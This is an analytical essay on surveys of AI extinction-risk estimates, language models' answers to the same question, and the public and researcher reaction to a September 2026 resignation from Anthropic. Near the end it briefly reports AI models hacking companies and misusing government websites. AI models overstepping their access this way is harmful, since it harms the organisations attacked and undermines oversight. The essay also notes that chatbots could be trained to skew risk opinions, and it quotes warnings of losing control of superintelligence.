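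There is also a dispute about who took part. AI Impacts gives the survey's response rate as 4%, and O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. Both are correct, since 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and 4% counts the 4,260 who remained in the analysis, out of 5,318 who finished. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 15% of the people contacted answered something and 14% reached the last question. The London survey is larger, but a smaller share of the people invited responded, and it paid nobody to take part. That leaves more room for bias, although it isn't clear whether worried or unworried people were more likely to ignore the invitation.

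### Whether a request for a probability steers the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach to surveying researchers. They argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Scientific American had reported similar objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He argued that asking about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI is an existential threat, and that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted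 it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the organisers hadn't included the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, even if others ask about something else.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the five-outcome question but not to the general extinction question. The general question does raise extinction with people who might never have brought it up themselves. It also asks for a number, and the format can greatly change the answer. In a 2023 survey of the public, FRI asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%. It asked others to complete "1 in X" after showing them examples of unlikely events, such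 as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million.

One explanation is that many people only want to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a low number such as 5% seems to express that, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 looks huge next to the odds of a lightning strike. However, FRI had changed both the format and the examples, so the examples may have pushed the second group's answers down, just as the percentage scale may have pushed the first group's up.

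AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. A researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny number. Only one study had found the effect. These points are reasonable for people who use percentages at work, but they don't replace a test. AI Impacts or FRI could randomly assign researchers to the two formats, with a third group that sees the examples but answers in percentages.

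Whatever the effect of the format, the survey in which 3.4% named existential risk doesn't contradict a median p(doom) of 5% or 10%. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but was almost certain that AI would flood the internet with false information next year, they might all name misinformation as their main worry. The median p(doom) would then be 10%, even though nobody named existential risk. AI Impacts says AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other problems.

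*How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman and Caviola, 2023) gives direct evidence that people separate how likely a disaster is from how high a priority it should have. In its studies of 2,541 people in the United States and China, the median American put human extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% likely to deserve the highest priority. The leaders at the February 2026 summit leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, despite their median of 25%, and favoured more work on how humans might use AI to seize power. Since the organisers asked where additional effort should go, some leaders may have thought that misaligned AI already got enough attention.

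The London survey therefore refutes the idea that extinction is what most researchers worry about unprompted, but it doesn't show that they consider the risk negligible. Campaigners on either side can quote only the kind of survey that supports their view.

### The same question put to 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times on 6 November 2026, without web access. The median was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%.

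The models' estimates varied far less than people's do. Nine-tenths of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle nine-tenths of estimates from researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Estimates from models released since March 2026 varied even less than those from earlier models, but were no higher. Letting a model reason for longer before answering barely changed its estimate.

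Kauk thinks these judgements are probably not independent. Companies train their models on much of what people have published, including AI Impacts' surveys and the opinions of well-known researchers. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters are mentioned in 18% of the explanations given with the answers, and may have influenced other answers without being mentioned. The narrow spread of the answers also suggests common sources. Combining 241 such answers therefore gives little more information than asking a handful of models.

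The models weren't simply repeating the 2023 median of 5% for the survey they were given. AI Impacts' newer median of 10% came out in September 2026, too late for about half of the models, which were available by March. But several other well-known figures are close to 10%, including the 2023 median for losing control of AI and the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's range, so a model that blended the published figures could easily produce an answer near 10%.

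Expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is the best evidence that models do more than repeat published estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities and that this affects their answers. However, expensive models may also have learned from different data or been trained differently in how to discuss risk. If the answers depended on what AI can do, they should also have changed as models greatly improved between 2023 and 2026, but there was no clear trend. Repetition is the more likely explanation for most of the result. Researchers could test this by training models without the published estimates and asking them the same question.

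People can now ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is, and most chatbots will give a similar figure. Someone who treats that figure as an independent expert opinion counts the human estimates behind it twice. Suppose everyone in the 2023 survey had asked a model, been told 10% and moved halfway towards it. The median would have risen from 5% to 7.5%, while the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 13.1%. Optimists and pessimists would have moved closer together without learning anything about AI. Later models might then be trained on that survey, and their answers would seem to confirm it.

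This also creates a new way for one company to influence the collective estimate. Without publishing an argument, a developer could train a popular chatbot to answer 1%, or 40%, and shift the opinions of people who defer to it. Kauk notes that developers' training choices probably already affect the answers, but nobody has measured how many people ask models for a p(doom) or how much they change their estimates afterwards.

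### Changing the figure without changing anyone's mind

The figure of 10% appears in four of these results, with a different meaning almost every time.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Leaders at the February 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | Median 25% |
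| Experts on the panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
| The same panel | The same | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Within five years, with no new measures | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
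| Researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues | None; they named their main worry | None | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Language models tested by Kauk | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |

An organisation can have good reasons for choosing any of these designs, but its choice can change the headline figure without changing what any respondent believes. If AI Impacts had reserved a tenth of the places in its 2023 survey for people like those at the February 2026 summit, and each group had kept its own average, the mean would have been 18.0% instead of 16.2%. That difference is almost as large as the rise AI Impacts later reported between 2023 and 2024. With half the places reserved, the mean would have been about 25%, and a newspaper could still have described the result as the opinion of AI experts.

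## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within a week US senators, television presenters and the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing whether AI might kill everyone. No earlier resignation had caused a reaction on this scale, so the episode is a useful case for studying one person's influence on p(doom). Attention to the subject plainly rose, but it is harder to establish whether public opinion shifted or researchers raised their estimates.

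### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) dates Coxon's seven-post thread on X to the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. In the thread, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. According to extracts in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026), he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

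Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate that made headlines. In the post, which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes, he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had reported the exchange by 07:33 GMT on 9 September. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he later described the risk from existing models as low.

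On the same day, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they built without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that week that a one in ten chance of human extinction from AI over the next ten years didn't seem "an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Politicians responded within about 48 hours. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell", and mentions a former British Treasury minister who wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

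Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the idea, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years to 2036, but some reports soon shortened the deadline. The Irish Times attributed a figure of more than 10% by the next football World Cup, in 2030, to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, apparently by combining Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. paddo also shortened the deadline, to "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about a 4% chance by the summer of 2030, so the Irish Times figure was more than twice what Hubinger's estimate implied.

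### Disclosed estimates and changed ones

Someone who publishes an estimate they have held for years informs other people, but would still give the same answer to a survey. Most of the figures that made news that autumn seem to have been estimates of this kind.

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He attributed most of that risk to what people do in the next few years to a decade, and he didn't expect his estimate to leave the range of 10–90% before the outcome was known. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian report of his remarks, also says that he had settled on that range several years earlier and felt unable to narrow it. He eventually decided that the honest course was to give the midpoint, so the 50% expresses the same uncertainty as the range.

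Nate Soares of MIRI puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 50%. He stopped paying into his pension about ten years ago because of this danger, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, so Coxon did not prompt his concern. Amodei's 25% estimate was also public well before the resignation. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) listed it on 6 August, along with Hinton's estimate of 10–20% over the next 30 years.

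It is less clear whether Hinton's estimate rose. With a constant yearly risk, 10–20% over 30 years would be about 3.5–7% over ten, so 10% within a decade looks like an increase. But if he thinks most of the danger will come in the first ten years, both figures could reflect the same belief. He may also have been judging Hubinger's number more than offering his own.

Christiano may have changed his view on timing. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he "now sees" a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% without giving a deadline. He could now expect the danger sooner without having changed that total, and a "meaningful risk" could be 3% or 30%.

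On 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that results inside the company had made him more confident that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop still better AI systems. This is the plainest account of a change of mind, but it concerns the pace of progress rather than the probability of extinction, and Pachocki credited the results, not another person's warning.

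Old estimates can still influence people who hear them for the first time. Some researchers suspected in 2021 that their colleagues gave lower figures in public than in private, and Coxon said the same of executives. If they were right, people who hear the private figures will know better what well-informed people believe, and could raise their own all-things-considered estimates without any new argument about AI.

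That will not work on people who distrust the insiders' judgement or motives. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses coloured by people's wishes, and she suspected that some of the warnings were partly marketing. Coxon had little to gain from marketing, since he gave up his equity to leave, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. But Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took his post for a blunder or an advertisement.

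The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman also remained sceptical, for a different reason. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own software. But he argues that they do so to pursue objectives that people set, and that great scientific advances such as general relativity did not come from working faster within an existing framework. He thinks anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain how such a process could produce new concepts. Coxon's thread gave testimony about what researchers fear, which doesn't answer this objection.

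### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views by 10 September and 169 million three days later, according to paddo. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million in two days for the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's and well over 100 times as many as Sharma's, a difference too large to be explained by counting errors.

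Coxon was junior to Leike and far less famous than Hinton, and his argument was not new, but the audience had changed. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that an event that looked fairly innocuous drew so much attention because the environment was very different. Lichtenberg points to anger about data centres, which were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

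Resentment of data centres can't be the whole explanation. According to polls, opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just when Sharma resigned, yet his post reached relatively few people. The backlash may have needed more time to build. But Coxon's warning also drew a reply from Hubinger, which Axios judged to have made it "vastly more explosive". It is unusual for a head of alignment research to confirm a warning while still employed by the company, and Hubinger gave a number that fits in a headline.

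That number had a different effect outside the laboratories. AI researchers can give a 10% estimate simply to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Axios compared it with hearing an aircraft maker's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared it with the New York Jets' slightly higher chance of reaching the American football play-offs. Members of the American public in AI Impacts' small poll had already given a median of 11%, so many people were probably surprised less by the size of the estimate than by who shared their fear.

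Lichtenberg also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and more people encounter it. A cascade can start by chance, depending on which accounts share a post first, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's enormous audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma or had better arguments.

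### What the public polls can and cannot show

Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico about the risk of human extinction from AI. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 Americans surveyed thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Across the six countries, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

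These numbers are large, but they measure opinion only in the week after the warnings, so they don't show whether it changed. Nobody can convert them into a p(doom) either, because one respondent's "moderate risk" may be 5% and another's 50%. Some respondents who saw a moderate or significant risk may have been no more pessimistic than Hubinger.

A CBS News and YouGov poll on 16–18 September then found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Hendrix (2026) collected the CBS result on the speed of AI development and four others, with their wording, in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

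| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate their systems' safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% slow down or stop |
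| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The Quinnipiac and CBS questions in this table are worded too differently to show whether opinion shifted. Support for slowing down or stopping was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the CBS poll about a week earlier, far more than their margins of error allow, and the share who wanted companies to stop was 30% in one poll and 12% in the other. But Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which is much easier to accept than an open-ended halt.

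The January and October polls are also not directly comparable. Both surveyed registered voters, and the figure rose from 59% to 71%, but Fox asked about the *use* of AI in the United States, while The Economist and YouGov asked about its advance. Even if the questions had been identical, the polls could not have shown which events in those eight months changed people's views.

The party figures are a little more informative. The share of Democrats who said AI was moving too quickly was 18 points higher in October than in the earlier poll, while the share of Republicans was five points higher. Wording alone could explain this only if it affected Democrats much more strongly than Republicans.

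Answers to a question that YouGov has repeated support the same conclusion. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest shares at 61% and 44%. These figures are directly comparable, and they show that concern rose substantially among liberals over about three years but did not rise among conservatives.

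Political loyalty is a simpler explanation for much of that rise than Coxon's warning. To have caused it, the warning must have persuaded liberals but hardly any conservatives, although politicians from both parties reacted to it. Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and The Washington Post reported that Democrats had made his resistance to AI regulation a theme of their midterm campaign. Much of the increase may also have come long before September, and only a poll with the same question from the days just before the resignation could rule that out.

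YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* discusses British opinion in the context of "a series of warnings" that week. Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano had all spoken by then, so even a sudden jump in British concern would not have been due to Coxon alone.

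### The other events of that summer

The problem of common shocks is unusually severe here because other events in the weeks around the resignation also gave people reason to worry. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI model it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon admitted to hacks by their own systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so concern among the companies' employees was already widespread and public two months before Coxon left.

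Coxon himself wrote that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more feasible. Polls should have moved in July and August if the attacks were the main cause of public concern, or after 8 September if the resignation was. If CBS and YouGov had also asked their September question of a similar sample at the start of the month, a change of about 3.5 points would have been large enough to distinguish from chance.

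Even daily forecasts of extinction would not separate Coxon's effect from that of other events at about the same time. Hubinger replied within hours. On 8 September OpenAI also announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Klainerman treats it as part of a run of achievements that unsettled his whole profession. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before. A forecaster who raised their estimate on 9 September might have been reacting to any of these events.

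Coxon's share of the other speakers' influence depends on what they would have done without him. Hubinger was answering Coxon's thread, so the effect of that reply is partly Coxon's. Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board must have taken some arranging, and he might have commented on the danger that week anyway. Coxon's part in Amodei's essay is the hardest to judge. The Blaze says warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted it, but the July letter had already called for tools to pace AI development, and Amodei had put a figure on the risk a year earlier.

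The answer may also depend on when the poll is taken. If public anger and the break-ins had made a panic likely, and some other resignation or incident would have set one off in October without Coxon, he would have had a large influence on a poll in mid-September and very little on one in December. There were many other possible triggers, such as Anthropic's disclosure in October that its models had misused government websites. Coxon almost certainly had a large influence on attention in the first few days, since the July attacks, the open letter and Pachocki's essay had not caused a comparable reaction before he posted.

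### What researchers said afterwards

In September 2026, AI Impacts published survey answers it had collected in December 2024, which readers could easily mistake for a response to the resignation. IBTimes UK, for example, cites one of the results shortly after Hubinger's estimate without saying when the researchers answered.

Between 1 and 9 October the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, in Romanian, reports that about 39% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, 16% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% favoured the present pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also reports a majority for slowing or stopping, apparently from the same poll. That majority is about 56 people.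 Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of around ten points, so the share among all such researchers could be below half.

Other answers sound more like estimates of doom. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative effect. The 9.7% measures something different from the mean of 9% that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, because AI Impacts averaged probabilities and Cybernews counted the people who expected that outcome. If every researcher thought an extremely bad outcome 10% likely and a good one 90% likely, AI Impacts' method would give 10% and Cybernews' would give zero.

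The poll isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' questions about speed either. In 2023 and 2024 about a third of AI Impacts' respondents said they would be most optimistic about the future if progress were slower. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, and its sample was much smaller and recruited differently. The gap between a third and 55% could reflect a real change of mind or any of these differences.

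The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet came closer to asking for a p(doom) when it questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper defined the risk as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. This is close to AI Impacts' general extinction question except for the deadline, which should lower the answers. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, other respondents called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

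If the other 47 researchers had averaged 10%, the three professors would have raised the mean to nearly 14%, or higher if the newspaper left out people who refused to give a number. The three also work at the same university and may have discussed the question, so their answers may not be independent. Without an earlier round of the same survey, the 50 answers can't show whether Coxon or anyone else had changed Nordic researchers' minds.

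Another reason not to expect a dramatic change in researchers' median is that Hubinger's figure was close to what the typical researcher already believed. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles from December 2024: a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. If everyone had moved halfway towards 10%, the quartiles would have become 5.5%, 10% and 17.5%, and the median would not have changed. Hubinger did say more than 10%, and within ten years, so a researcher who deferred to him might give a somewhat higher answer to a question with no deadline. But many of those already at 25% or above would have had to lower their estimates to agree with him.
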